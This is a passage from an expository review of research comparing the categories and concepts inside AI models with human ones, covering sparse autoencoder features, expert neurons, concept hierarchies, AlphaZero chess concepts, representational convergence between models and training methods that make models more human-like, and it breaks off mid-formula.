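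The overlap does have meaning, though. When the researchers grouped 30,000 snippets of ordinary text by shared features, many groups had an obvious topic, such as political conferences. Another group contained the openings of pages that list the meanings of an ambiguous name. These snippets all included the words "may refer to", but their features overlapped most on the names themselves, which had nothing else in common. "Name that is about to be disambiguated" is a sensible category for a program that predicts text, though few people would have thought of it.

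### Features of a yellow shovel

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If features worked like a list of properties, adding "yellow" should add features to *shovel* and remove few or none. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 sequences, in each of which they put up to five adjectives in front of a noun. They recorded the features active at the noun itself and calculated

share lost = (features active for the noun alone but not in the longer phrase) / (features active for the noun alone)

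Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features disappeared. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and five adjectives removed roughly 20 percentage points more than one did. Losses were greater in deeper layers, where a single adjective removed about half of the noun's features.

SAEs can pass this kind of test under ideal conditions. When the researchers made artificial states by adding up known directions, SAEs with enough features mostly kept the old ones active when a new direction was added. Losses of old features were similar in SAEs with and without a fixed limit on the number of active features, so the limit doesn't seem to explain the losses, even though it forces a new feature to displace an old one.

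In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active at some earlier layer. Around 80% of these had scores close to zero at the noun, so they seem to have faded rather than been strongly suppressed. But in Mistral 7B, nearly all had clearly negative scores.

Interference, as in the two-neuron example, may explain part of the loss. Bolik and colleagues added random feature directions to the states of Gemma models and saw similar-sized losses in some early and middle layers. However, only the losses from real adjectives grew with depth.

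Some features active at a noun probably concern its place in the sentence or the words likely to follow it, and these can reasonably change after an adjective. Their loss therefore doesn't show that the model has lost half its information about the shovel. The lost features were also slightly harder to describe in words than those that stayed. Even so, a large part of a word's feature set depends on the phrase around it, which helps explain why overlap is a poor guide to human categories.

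### Neurons that agree with people

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, got a much more favourable result without an SAE. They started with a concept and searched for neurons that detect it, instead of starting with a neuron and asking what it responds to.

For *cat*, they had a language model write 400 sentences about cats. For each neuron, they ranked these and 1,000 sentences about other things by how strongly the neuron responded. A neuron counted as an expert on cats if its average precision, which is higher when the cat sentences are nearer the top, was above 0.5. A random ranking would score about 0.29. They measured the similarity of two concepts by the Jaccard overlap of their experts, which is the number of neurons that are experts on both concepts divided by the number that are experts on at least one.

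The researchers compared this overlap with human similarity ratings for 1,000 word pairs. The correlation was 0.70 for the open model Pythia with 70 million parameters, 0.77 with 1 billion and 0.79 with 12 billion. Agreement between people was 0.84. The published version, *ExpertLens* (2026), reports that expert neurons match the level of agreement between people and do significantly better than SAE features.

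Model size can't explain why this result differs so much from that of Bolik and colleagues, because even the smallest Pythia did well. The difference in test items probably explains much of the gap. If a model could only separate the more similar half of 1,000 pairs from the less similar half, and ordered the pairs randomly within each half, its rank correlation with people would still be about 0.75. Typicality requires finer distinctions, because all the items belong to one category. A model that can separate *cat* and *dog* from *cat* and *car* may be unable to rank a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that their task may be too simple to distinguish between models.

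The results also depend on the method. Four hundred sentences make clear which sense of a word is meant and average out the effects of any one phrase, while Bolik and colleagues used a single short template. An expert neuron must respond to the concept across many sentences, whereas an SAE set includes every feature active at that moment, perhaps even those for grammar.

Some of the agreement may come from the sentences used. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a sentence about cats may also mention dogs. A neuron that responds to writing about pets could therefore count as an expert on both. The overlap would then reflect which things people write about together rather than how similar those things are, though the two are related.

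Their comparison also put embeddings at a disadvantage. The highest correlation for embeddings was only 0.25, but the researchers took them from the final layer and gave the model each word on its own. Linhardt and colleagues chose the best layer and found that embeddings agreed with people about as often as the average rater did. To settle the disagreement, someone would need to run the expert-neuron method on the old typicality ratings, which nobody seems to have done.

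### Category trees in the geometry

Human categories fit inside broader ones, and expert neurons show some of this structure. Fedzechkina and colleagues chose ten broad categories with four members each and, for each category, found the neurons that were experts on all four members. Of the neurons shared by *dog*, *cat*, *horse* and *cheetah*, 42% were also experts on *animal*. Across the ten categories, this share ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. It was less than 15% when the broad category didn't match the members, such as *animal* with four items of clothing.

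Members of a category shared more neurons with one another than with the category's name. For example, *motorcycle* shared more neurons with *bicycle* than with *vehicle*. This supports the suspicion that similarity to a category's name is a poor measure of typicality, whether the comparison uses neurons or embeddings.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a more exact account. They give each category a vector, meaning a direction with a length, and predict that the vector for *animal* is at right angles to whatever must be added to it to get *mammal*:

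animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

For example, *animal* could be (2, 0, 0), *mammal* (2, 1, 0) and *bird* (2, −1, 0). Moving from *mammal* to *bird* changes only the second number, so the state remains equally animal-like. This helps a model that predicts words switch from mammal words to bird words without making plant words more likely. Four alternatives at the same level, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, should form the corners of a tetrahedron.

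Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet categories and found the predicted pattern in Gemma. Their 2025 conference version added Llama 3.

However, the pattern may have little to do with meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that the right angles and the solids appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. For example, suppose four unrelated words have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). We can label all four a category and the first two a subcategory, and represent each group by the average of its word vectors. The category is then at (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the subcategory at (½, ½, 0, 0). Subtracting the category from the subcategory gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is at right angles to the category, although neither group means anything. Park and colleagues used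 a more elaborate estimate than an average, but the example shows why a right angle alone is weak evidence of a hierarchy.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) provides better evidence. It uses how often words appear near each other in text to predict that the directions along which embeddings vary most will separate the large branches of a category tree, and that directions with less variation will separate the smaller ones. This pattern appeared in both Word2Vec and large language models. The study concludes that the hierarchy is real but doesn't need exact right angles. If so, models have nested categories largely because text does, and they may nest things differently from people wherever writing habits don't match human categories.

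Park and colleagues' method is also limited to concepts that are a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) therefore learns a mapping from a member at an earlier layer to its category at a later one, which lets it handle multi-token names such as Babe Ruth, a member of the category of baseball players. Many company names would also need this mapping because they span several tokens.

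### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can also distort the hierarchy it is supposed to reveal. One way is feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Suppose the bird feature in the earlier example splits into songbird and seabird. *Robin* and *penguin* now share only animal and wings, two of eight features, and their similarity falls from 0.43 to 0.25. *Penguin* and *trout* still score 0.29, so *penguin* is now closer to *trout* than to *robin*, even though the model hasn't changed.

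In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to some of its own members because a more specific feature represents them instead. Training an SAE to use few features encourages this. Suppose the directions for *tennis* and *racket* are at right angles, each has length 1, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate features need a total strength of 2 to represent this state, but a single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild it with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If rackets nearly always come with tennis, an SAE that penalises total strength can lower the penalty by including the tennis direction in the racket feature and leaving the general tennis feature off. Anyone who collected the pictures that activate the tennis feature would find the rackets missing, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't connect them with tennis.

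In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in six types of SAE. They used the internal states of three vision models, so the results may not carry over fully to text. For most types, they built a tree by linking specific features to general ones that were usually active at the same time. They then checked, among other things, whether the specific features really were more specific and whether general and specific features rose and fell together.

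Most of the trees had only two levels, or a few features beyond the second. Ordinary SAEs produced sensible groups, but when a general feature was active, the more specific features under it often were not. Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form of absorption, in which both features are active but the general one gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. In the one type of SAE with the hierarchy built in, general and specific features were active together as intended, but the supposedly specific ones were generally no more specific than their parents.

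These faults were similar for all three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute them mainly to how SAEs are trained. Some odd groups seem to come from the model instead. In CLIP, one feature for *pool* covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. The captions CLIP learned from use the same word for things that look very different, and a model that had learned from pictures alone probably wouldn't group them. Angels also appeared among the birds, probably because of their wings.

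Researchers can check in a few ways whether an odd category belongs to the model or to the SAE. A category that the model uses should survive a change in the SAE's size or training, and should usually be detectable in the raw states. Switching its feature on or off should also change what the model does. Bolik and colleagues made a partial check of this kind for the yellow shovel. Most of their Gemma results came from SAEs designed to reduce absorption, and these lost about as many features as other types. Absorption is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although all the SAEs could share some other fault. Finance researchers who group companies by SAE features have the same problem, since an unexpected group could reflect something real about the companies or an artifact of the SAE's dictionary.

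### Chess concepts without a name

All of these studies start from human categories or name features after finding them. A model could use a category that people have no word for, and comparing the model with human ratings would never reveal it. Chess is a good place to look for such categories because programs play much better than people, and researchers can check whether a new idea helps.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers picked positions in which two late versions of the program preferred different moves, because the difference between those versions was probably something sophisticated.

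For each position, they took the continuation AlphaZero chose and several that it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal states *z*, using as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step. The direction stands for something that the chosen plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of these directions were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that were good examples of the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new examples. They also trained it on random positions for comparison. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, largely because the researchers needed an earlier version that didn't already know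 the concept.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded internal states for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. The filter is only a rough guide to what people know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

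Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

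Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but unlike the student network's test, theirs did not include practice on unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison. The grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The scores could also understate what they learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

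One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to that square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The grandmaster doesn't seem to have learned another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. He or she found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

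Neither concept is completely foreign. Provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea, and when the researchers compared the concepts with ones that people had already labelled, they found strong links to space, recapturing, active rooks and king safety. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero prioritises these considerations differently, for instance by putting less weight on early king safety. In the trust study, people and models likewise recognised the same traits but combined them differently. An unnamed category may often be an unfamiliar combination of concepts that people have already named.

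Familiar chess concepts can also become harder to detect inside a strong program. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained simple classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the model's internal states. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but was typically 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. Accuracy also fell on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. For example, one method's accuracy at detecting knights on strong outposts fell from 84% to 72%.

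Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations a model uses to win games diverge from human thinking. But by the later layers, the model may already have used a concept to choose its move and no longer need to represent it separately, just as a person who has decided where to put a knight can stop thinking about outposts.

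## Why models' categories differ: theory, training records and comparisons between models

Researchers disagree about whether models should develop human categories as they become more capable. Some think the world has a structure that any good enough learner will discover. Others think categories depend on a learner's goals, senses and experience, all of which differ between models and people. So far, models seem to share broad categories of everyday things with people and with one another, but finer distinctions vary much more. Only a few studies have tested explanations for this by changing one possible cause at a time.

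### The case for shared categories

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed that most of a system's details don't matter at a distance. To predict whether a gas tank will burst, for example, you need to know the pressure, not the position of every molecule. According to the hypothesis, human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and many kinds of learner will settle on roughly the same ones. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if a learner predicted the world as well as people do without having anything that corresponded to common human concepts. Wentworth hoped to test the hypothesis directly by building an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would find the abstractions in an environment.

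Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a limited version. They consider two learners that make the same predictions about the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the observations are an animal's feathers and its song, and one learner explains both by the animal's species. Species is a natural variable if it meets two conditions:

- Once you know the species, the feathers tell you nothing more about the song.
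- You can work out the species from the feathers alone or from the song alone.

Suppose the other learner has a hidden variable that also accounts for the whole connection between feathers and song, so that the two are independent once you know its value. Feathers and song each determine the species. If more than one species were still possible, knowing the feathers would therefore help you predict the song, and the two would not be independent. So the value of the other learner's variable must determine the species.

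The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met, and real categories rarely meet them exactly. Birds come fairly close because, as Rosch observed, their attributes occur in bundles. Barsalou's category of things to save from a burning house does not, because you can't tell from a stereo's appearance that it belongs with the dog. So the theorem gives a reason to expect agreement about birds, but not about categories that people put together for a goal. It also assumes that the learners observe the same things. A model that learns only from text never sees a colour, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to agree with people about colour, and such models often match people poorly there.

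In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different goals and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because pictures and text both reflect the same world. They give two main reasons to expect this. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so general models have less room to differ. Larger models can also represent more possible solutions, so the best one is more likely to be among them.

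Their main measure compares each item's nearest neighbours in two models. If *robin* is closest to *sparrow*, *eagle* and *penguin* in one model and to *sparrow*, *eagle* and *bat* in another, the models share two of three neighbours, for a score of 0.67. Across 78 vision models, the average score was higher among the more capable models than among the weaker ones. On Wikipedia images and captions, better language models also shared more neighbours with vision models.

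This would be weak evidence if the models were similar because of something else they share, such as their design or the human-made data they learn from. Huh and colleagues also concede that different senses may limit convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Models could also become more like one another without becoming more like people. GPT-5.4, for example, matched people's judgements of how similar objects are less well than some much weaker open models did.

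### The case for different categories

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to expect AI models' concepts to differ from human ones. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and a learner's needs and design may determine which it uses. For some tasks, other concepts may be more useful than the human ones, and a model trained on those tasks could find them. The world's real structure may also be very unlike human concepts, in which case models' concepts would become less human as the models became more accurate.

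However, new concepts take computation to develop and sometimes to use. Nobody would calculate a cannonball's path from quantum mechanics if ordinary mechanics would do. The essay therefore predicts little divergence for things people can perceive, such as dogs, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. It predicts more divergence in mathematics and physics, and in specialised concepts that exist for a purpose, such as the concept of a pawn, which nobody would have without chess.

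Industry sectors and types of military threat are probably more like pawns than dogs. If models with very different goals independently learned the same specialised categories, that would be strong evidence against the essay's argument. The unfamiliar chess concepts found in AlphaZero are some evidence for the argument, although many seemed to be new combinations of ideas chess players already had.

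One reader commented on Wentworth's post that languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions even though people have nearly identical brains. This is a serious objection to the idea that the world determines every category. Colour vocabularies, for example, vary widely between languages. But the variation has limits. Most colour vocabularies are nearly as accurate as their complexity allows, and the broad structure of people's concepts is similar across cultures. The world may therefore limit which categories are reasonable without determining which of them people use.

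### Whether models are converging

The evidence for convergence partly depends on how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways larger models can look more alike even when they are not.

One is width, the number of dimensions in the embeddings. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common score that compares the whole arrangement of items in two models. For *n* items with purely random, unrelated embeddings of *d* dimensions, it comes to roughly

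d / (n + d)

With 1,000 items, this is about 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions. The chance level for the overlap between sets of *k* nearest neighbours is only k / (n − 1), regardless of the number of dimensions. For ten neighbours among 1,000 items, that is about 0.01.

Greater depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 32-layer models give 1,024, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

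To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model so that they no longer corresponded to those in the other. They repeated this many times, including the search for the best layers, to find a threshold τ that chance would rarely exceed. A score *s* above the threshold becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and anything lower becomes zero. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 is thus only 0.2 after correction. With this correction, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Models still increasingly agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were.

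Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) consider global convergence an open question because, as they show in *From Plato to Aristotle*, correcting for taking the maximum score over layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the scores that kept their trend differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale. For now, agreement about neighbours seems to be a safer finding than global convergence.

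Shared architecture may also explain some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612, against 0.864 for untrained models with random parameters. The study concludes that much of the convergence comes from architecture and that training makes models less alike. However, untrained networks may match because they pass on similarities already present in their input, while trained models could be alike for different reasons. We therefore can't subtract one number from the other to find out how much the trained models learned in common.

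Even real agreement between models doesn't show that they represent the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that to show this, researchers would need to examine how a model uses its representations in a task. *Convergence Without Understanding* partly supports this concern, since the models it studied were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

### Where models disagree with one another

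Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from BERT-style encoders to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the models two at a time on ordinary web sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all sentence pairs. When they kept only pairs close together in at least one of the two models, it fell to 0.31 with each sentence's neighbourhood covering 20% of the set, and to 0.10 with neighbourhoods covering 0.5%.

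The lowest figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because it is based on pairs that are close in at least one model. Many of those pairs are far apart in the other model, which lowers the correlation. A second version, which gave nearby pairs more weight without a cut-off, avoided this problem and showed the same pattern. But any correlation tends to fall when the distances cover a narrow range, because small errors then matter more.

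This is compatible with the finding by Gröger and colleagues, because agreement about neighbours can rise as models improve and still be weaker than agreement about the overall layout. Two models asked for the ten companies most like a given one may therefore produce rather different lists, even if both separate banks from airlines.

Wu and Khosla also tested which changes in meaning affect the agreement between models by giving one model the original sentences and the other altered ones. Logical changes, such as changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping the roles in sentences such as "The president advised the doctor" barely affected it. For such sentences, the models' agreement seems to depend largely on which words appear. By this measure, two headlines that differ only in which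 company is suing the other might look nearly identical.

Large changes in word order do matter. Scrambling the words in sentences reduced the correlation from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing the sentences reduced it only to 0.44. But some of the agreement between the models has little to do with meaning. The correlation was still 0.31 when both models received lists of made-up words, compared with about 0.48 for sentences with one made-up word.

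### Monkeys, pictures and language

Monkeys have eyes and visual brains much like ours but no human language or culture, so they can help show what can be learned from vision alone. Wang (2026), in *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, describes experiments by Han Zhang, Gouki Okazawa and colleagues. Three monkeys learned to sort pictures into two groups across more than ten tasks and about 315,000 trials. The researchers rewarded correct choices and then showed new pictures to see which rule the monkeys had learned.

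The monkeys learned common categories in two or three days. They could apply the rules to new pictures, sometimes even to kinds of object they had never seen in training. These rules included animate versus inanimate, indoor versus outdoor, and physically large versus small. Control tests made it unlikely that the monkeys had memorised pictures or relied on a single cue such as fur. When the researchers assigned pictures or kinds of object to groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly. This supports the idea that some categories are easier to learn because of how the world looks.

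However, the monkeys failed to extend a rule that separated Eastern from Western cultural objects, though people did this well. Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people behaved more like networks trained to match images with language.

A plausible reading is that vision provides categories such as living things, while language and culture provide others. But the study didn't isolate language as the cause. Monkeys and people also differ in their brains and upbringing, and laboratory monkeys have little reason to notice where a teapot was made. Wang asks whether monkeys with richer experience could learn the cultural rules. The two kinds of network may also differ in ways other than language, such as how many pictures they learned from.

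Language models are in almost the opposite position, because text contains a great deal about culture but conveys colour, texture and movement only indirectly. If both cultural and perceptual experience matter, models that learn from text should do relatively well on cultural categories and worse on perceptual ones. Their weaker results on colour and bodily action fit this prediction, though adding images to their training hasn't consistently helped.

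Language also doesn't guarantee that a network will use the same features people do. Wang mentions a network that classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because it relied on texture, while people still saw a cat.

### Size, width and training

For vision models, the training objective and data seem to matter more than size for agreement with people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* used an odd-one-out task with pictures and found that the objective and data had a much larger effect than model size and architecture, which had essentially none. The networks represented food and animals well, whereas these were among the worse categories for language models in the comparison by Studdiford and colleagues. The studies scored agreement differently, but the contrast would make sense if people rely heavily on appearance to compare animals and food.

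For language models, Studdiford and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates each factor's contribution with the others held constant. Besides instruction training, three factors predicted better agreement: the width of the embeddings, the width of the layers that process each token separately, and the length of text a model can accept. The amount of training data correlated with agreement when considered alone (0.33), but neither it nor parameter count reliably improved the prediction once the other factors were included.

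The paper's summary also lists the size of the attention heads, the parts of a model that let one token draw on others. Head size correlated with agreement on its own (0.30) but wasn't significant in the full regression. The number of heads correlated at 0.52 on its own, yet predicted slightly worse agreement once the other factors were included. Such reversals can happen when the factors vary together, so the ranking of architectural details deserves little weight. The instruction-training result is better supported, partly because it also appeared for 213 words about emotions.

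Agreement with people was also related to general ability. It correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only at 0.36 with scores on MUSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. One would expect this, since the human-similarity task requires knowledge about objects and the ability to follow instructions. Studdiford and colleagues couldn't examine the kinds of text the models learned from, because many developers publish too little about it. If training text is a main cause of the differences, the regression could have missed it or attributed its effect to another factor.

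Linhardt and colleagues found that larger models made more human-like choices but didn't have more human-like representations.

### When human categories appear during training

Shani and colleagues studied 57 saved versions of one model, OLMo-7B, from training step 1,000 to step 557,000, by which point it had been trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens. For each version, they clustered the words from the old psychology experiments and compared the clusters with human categories. Agreement, measured by adjusted mutual information (AMI), rose from near zero to about 0.45 by step 100,000. They report that the model reached 80% of its final agreement within the first 10% of training.

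Agreement then improved slowly, while the layer that matched people best moved from layer 29 to layer 23. Shani and colleagues interpret this as the model reorganising its representations to be more efficient, and suggest this may explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

The early rise suggests that broad categories are easy to learn from text, and that more of the same training would close the remaining gap only slowly. The evidence for a reorganisation is weaker, because if several layers match people almost equally well, small changes could alter which layer matches best. Other measures, such as how many parts of the text the model attends to, changed with similar timing, but many things change quickly early in training and slowly later. The results also come from a single training run, with no variation in the data or the training goal, so they can show when the categories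 appeared but not what caused them.

### Changing one cause at a time

Comparing the same model before and after a change gives better evidence about causes than comparing different models. Studdiford and colleagues did this for the few model families that publish intermediate versions. Agreement with people tended to improve both after training on example answers and after training on judgments about which of two answers was better. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had less effect. These comparisons are evidence that instruction training helps cause the agreement, although the agreement scores still came from written answers.

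Huh and colleagues report a change in the other direction. CLIP models, which had learned to match images with captions, were unusually similar to language models, but became less similar after further training to classify images into a fixed set of categories. The new goal apparently moved the models away from the arrangement they had learned from language, which is evidence against any claim that training goals don't matter. The finding concerns similarity between models, though, not similarity to people.

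The most controlled experiment is by Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*. They gave models invented categories made entirely of nonsense words, so the models couldn't have seen them before. Eight invented things formed four pairs, which formed two larger groups. Things in the same group shared properties, but no sentence named a group. The researchers mixed sentences about these properties into the models' ordinary training text, where they made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

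They also taught the models a new property of one thing, such as "bisder chubbles bragely", and never mentioned it for its partner, *ruper*. If a model had learned the categories, it should find the property more likely for *ruper* than properties it had seen only with things from other pairs. The score is the difference in log-probability:

advantage = log p(partner's property) − average log p(properties from other pairs)

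If a model gave the partner's property a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.005, the advantage would be log 4, or about 1.4. An advantage of zero would mean the model did not generalise by category.

The models did generalise by category. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text and kept everything else, the advantage disappeared. This shows fairly directly that shared properties in text can cause a model to form categories, even if it only learns to predict the next word. After training, clustering the internal states of OLMo 2 1B also recovered the tree of groups exactly, which it could not do before.

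After the researchers stopped adding the sentences that supported the categories, the models gradually lost the tendency to generalise by category. When the researchers regrouped the same invented things, the models learned the new groups less well than models that had never seen the old ones. A model that keeps learning from newer text could have similar difficulty regrouping companies that change their business.

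Models first trained on more ordinary text generalised more strongly, but larger models generalised less given the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately, so it relies less on categories. The larger Pythia models did memorise faster and generalise more slowly, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't interfere with memorisation to test it.

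The experiment used only eight nonsense words in a perfect tree, while real categories are larger and messier, and it did not involve people. It therefore shows how text can create categories in a model, but not how much of the mismatch with people comes from text. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models on different kinds of text, or with and without images, and comparing each with people. Studdiford and colleagues call for experiments of this kind. Until they are done, the evidence that width, language and images affect how human-like models are is mostly correlational.

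Sobotka and colleagues also tested what happens when a prompt contradicts the categories a model learned in training. They trained models to treat one pair of invented things as most alike, then gave examples in the prompt that implied a different pairing. After enough examples, the models used the pairing implied by the prompt. A user could perhaps correct an outdated grouping of products or companies this way, but a misleading document in the prompt could also replace a good grouping with a bad one.

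## Training models towards human categories

The best test of whether differences in categories matter is to make a model's categories more human and measure what else changes. More human categories improved image models' performance on unfamiliar pictures, but have so far brought small gains in language models. Some researchers would rather leave a model's categories as they are and help people understand them, since human categories also contain mistakes.

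### Predicting a set of words

Language models usually learn to predict the exact next word. If the text says a sticker can be *placed* somewhere and the model expected *attached*, training counts that as an error. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, instead gave credit for any word that means the same in context. If S is the text so far and T* is the set of acceptable words, the loss that training tries to reduce is

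loss = −log Σ p(t | S), summed over every word t in T*

Suppose a model gives *placed* a probability of 0.10, *attached* 0.15, *put* 0.05 and *stuck* 0.10. The ordinary loss is −log 0.10, or 2.3, while the loss for the whole set is −log 0.40, or 0.9. The set's loss would still be 0.9 if one word had all of the 0.40. So the new loss stops penalising synonyms, but it doesn't train the model to spread its probability among them.

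Zhang and colleagues used the models themselves to find synonyms. For each noun, verb or adjective that was a single token, they took the model's 100 most likely next words and kept up to ten whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with the original's. In another version, they used an instruction-trained model to pick the synonyms. They then briefly trained nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on about 2 million further tokens.

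They compared the models' embeddings with human ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning. The table shows the average correlation over nine data sets for four of the models. The last two columns show the results with added contrastive training, which directly pulls together the embeddings of two sentences when one implies the other and pushes them apart when the sentences contradict each other.

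| Model | Before | Ordinary further training | Synonym sets | Random sets | Synonym sets, then contrastive | Random sets, then contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.551 | 0.468 | 0.805 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.529 | 0.442 | 0.824 | 0.820 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.425 | 0.442 | 0.485 | 0.189 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.559 | 0.467 | 0.772 | 0.769 |

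Training on synonym sets did better than ordinary further training in all nine models, but only by 0.016 on average. Training on random sets made agreement worse, so the benefit depends on the words having related meanings. Contrastive training raised the correlations far more and erased those differences, even for the Qwen model that random sets had badly damaged. Someone who only needs embeddings that group text as people would is probably better off with contrastive training.

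The main drawback was that the model became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model finds the actual next words less surprising, was 1 to 2 points higher overall than after ordinary further training, although it was lower for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Scores rose slightly on science and factual questions but not on commonsense questions. Zhang and colleagues also got about the same gain in agreement when they used a synonym set for only one word per passage. The training may therefore shift the model towards meaning in general while teaching it little about particular categories.

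A model that agrees with people about sentences may still group bats with birds. The method could also merge things that people keep apart. In "shares ___ on Tuesday", *rose* and *fell* both fit and often have similar embeddings, so a filter based on embeddings might treat them as synonyms. Zhang and colleagues warn that their training could make concepts too broad and amplify stereotypes, because models build the sets with little human input.

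### Teaching image models from human comparisons

The strongest evidence that human-like categories can help comes from vision models. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on features like background colour and texture.

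Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started from the human odd-one-out choices in the THINGS data, which cover only 1,854 images. According to Lampinen and Greff, large models trained directly on so few images fit them too closely and forget much of what they knew. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the choices to build a teacher model, which could then label many more images:

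1. They took SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, and left it unchanged. On top of it they trained a simple transformation, x′ = Wx + b, that moves each embedding x so that similarities between images match human choices, including how unsure people were.
2. They sorted over a million images from the ImageNet collection into 500 clusters using the teacher's embeddings. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher estimate how likely each pair was to be the most similar.
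3. They trained other vision models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for changing the models too much.

For one triplet, the training loss is

loss = Σ p log(p / q)

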